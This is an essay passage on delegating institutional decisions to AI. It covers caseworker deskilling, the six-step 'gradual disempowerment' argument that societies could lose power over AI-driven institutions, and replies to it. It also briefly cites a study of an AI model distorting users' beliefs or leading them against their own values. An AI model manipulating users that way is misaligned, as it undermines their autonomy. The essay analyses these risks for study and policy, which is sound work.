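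How long it takes to rebuild a workforce depends on how many experienced people remain to train recruits. Suppose a benefits agency once had 2,000 caseworkers and each experienced caseworker can train one recruit a year. If the agency kept 200 and nobody quit, it would be back to 2,000 in a little over three years. If it kept 20, it would need between six and seven years.

Those who stay may also lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted the software and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they did so within months,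 despite having worked for years without AI.

Skills can disappear before a machine takes over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. The resulting shortage makes automation more necessary. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. It is plausible, though, since a student who expects software to decide benefit claims in five years has little reason to train as a caseworker now.

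An institution may also come to depend on more decisions than people could make without software. If a country required every adult website to check ages and the software proved unreliable, the sites couldn't hire enough clerks to inspect millions of identity documents instead. The legislature would have to relax the requirement or accept that many sites would close.

Option value is a reason to keep some caseworkers even when a new system seems better than they are. The agency will learn a lot in the first few years about how the system handles new laws and unusual claimants, and it can act on what it learns only if someone can take over. But if the caseworkers have a 6% error rate and the system has 4%, letting them decide 1,000 cases a year adds about 20 mistakes. The agency could avoid most of these by having the caseworkers and the system decide the same cases separately and looking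 closely at any disagreement before acting. The caseworkers would stay in practice, and the agency would find out where the system goes wrong.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues fear that whole societies could lose the ability to take power back from machines, even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Their reasoning can be put in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
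2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, competition will push institutions to use it.
4. Institutions that need people less will also respond to them less.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in others, as when companies use their profits from AI to shape politics.
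6. So people could permanently lose the power to direct their societies.

The 2,000 caseworkers who could refuse a government's order are an example of the second step. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

Oil states offer some evidence for this. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and one of his explanations was that their governments had less need to tax people. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link in 2011 after following countries over long periods. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep a lot of influence after they stop working, because they vote. But they live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their influence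 does not show what would happen if hardly anybody's work were needed.

The third step is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages and other payments for labour have stayed around 60% of American national output for more than a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be evidence that the economy was starting to depend less on human labour.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that the model might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. The paper does not treat all deference as disempowering, since a person who takes good advice may still be acting on her own values. It suggests a link between disempowerment in conversations and the larger scenario, in which teams of people and AI that drift from human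 values outcompete people working alone. However, the count is little evidence of whether institutions can withdraw power from a machine.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not paused since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, but replacing people in almost every role would require much more. The objection is weaker for a single institution, because an agency that had dismissed its caseworkers would struggle to replace them even if AI never improved again.

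Another reply is that people will keep their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold assets, points out that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and tax those assets. This is a good answer to the claim that economic change alone removes political control. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that votes will matter less as states stop depending on voters, so anyone making this reply needs to give a reason to expect governments to keep obeying voters.

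*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a town can have clean water without running the waterworks, as long as it can find out when the water is bad and replace the operator. Losing skills and dismissing staff puts the ability to replace the operator at risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Heavy reliance on machines is not enough. By this test, an agency that needs seven years to retrain its staff has not lost its power permanently. The paper accepts, though, that many delegations, each reasonable by itself, can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore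 make a good case that a society could find it slow and expensive to take power back, but a weaker case that it could never do so.

### Whether software is easier to change than a bureaucracy

Defenders of delegation can reply that bureaucracies are hard to change too. Dutch officials applied their ruinous interpretation of the childcare law for over a decade, whereas a company can update its software everywhere overnight. Kulveit and colleagues themselves observe that people can modify AI systems far more quickly than they can develop human skills. For example, according to SmarterArticles, a senior Meta executive wrote in January 2025 that 10% to 20% of Meta's removals the month before might have been mistakes. By May, Meta was reporting about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter than in the last quarter of 2024.

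This is an advantage when the institution knows what is wrong, but errors can also spread quickly. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025. A bureaucracy could hardly double its mistakes that fast, because thousands of officials would have to start making them at once.

An agency can also change a system without taking back the power to decide. If it updates its software every month, it still relies on software, and if a vendor controls the model, the agency may have to wait for the vendor to fix it. The agency also needs people who can recognise a bad decision without the machine's help. It can check whether it still has such people by giving staff a sample of new cases each year without the software's output and measuring how quickly and how well they decide them.
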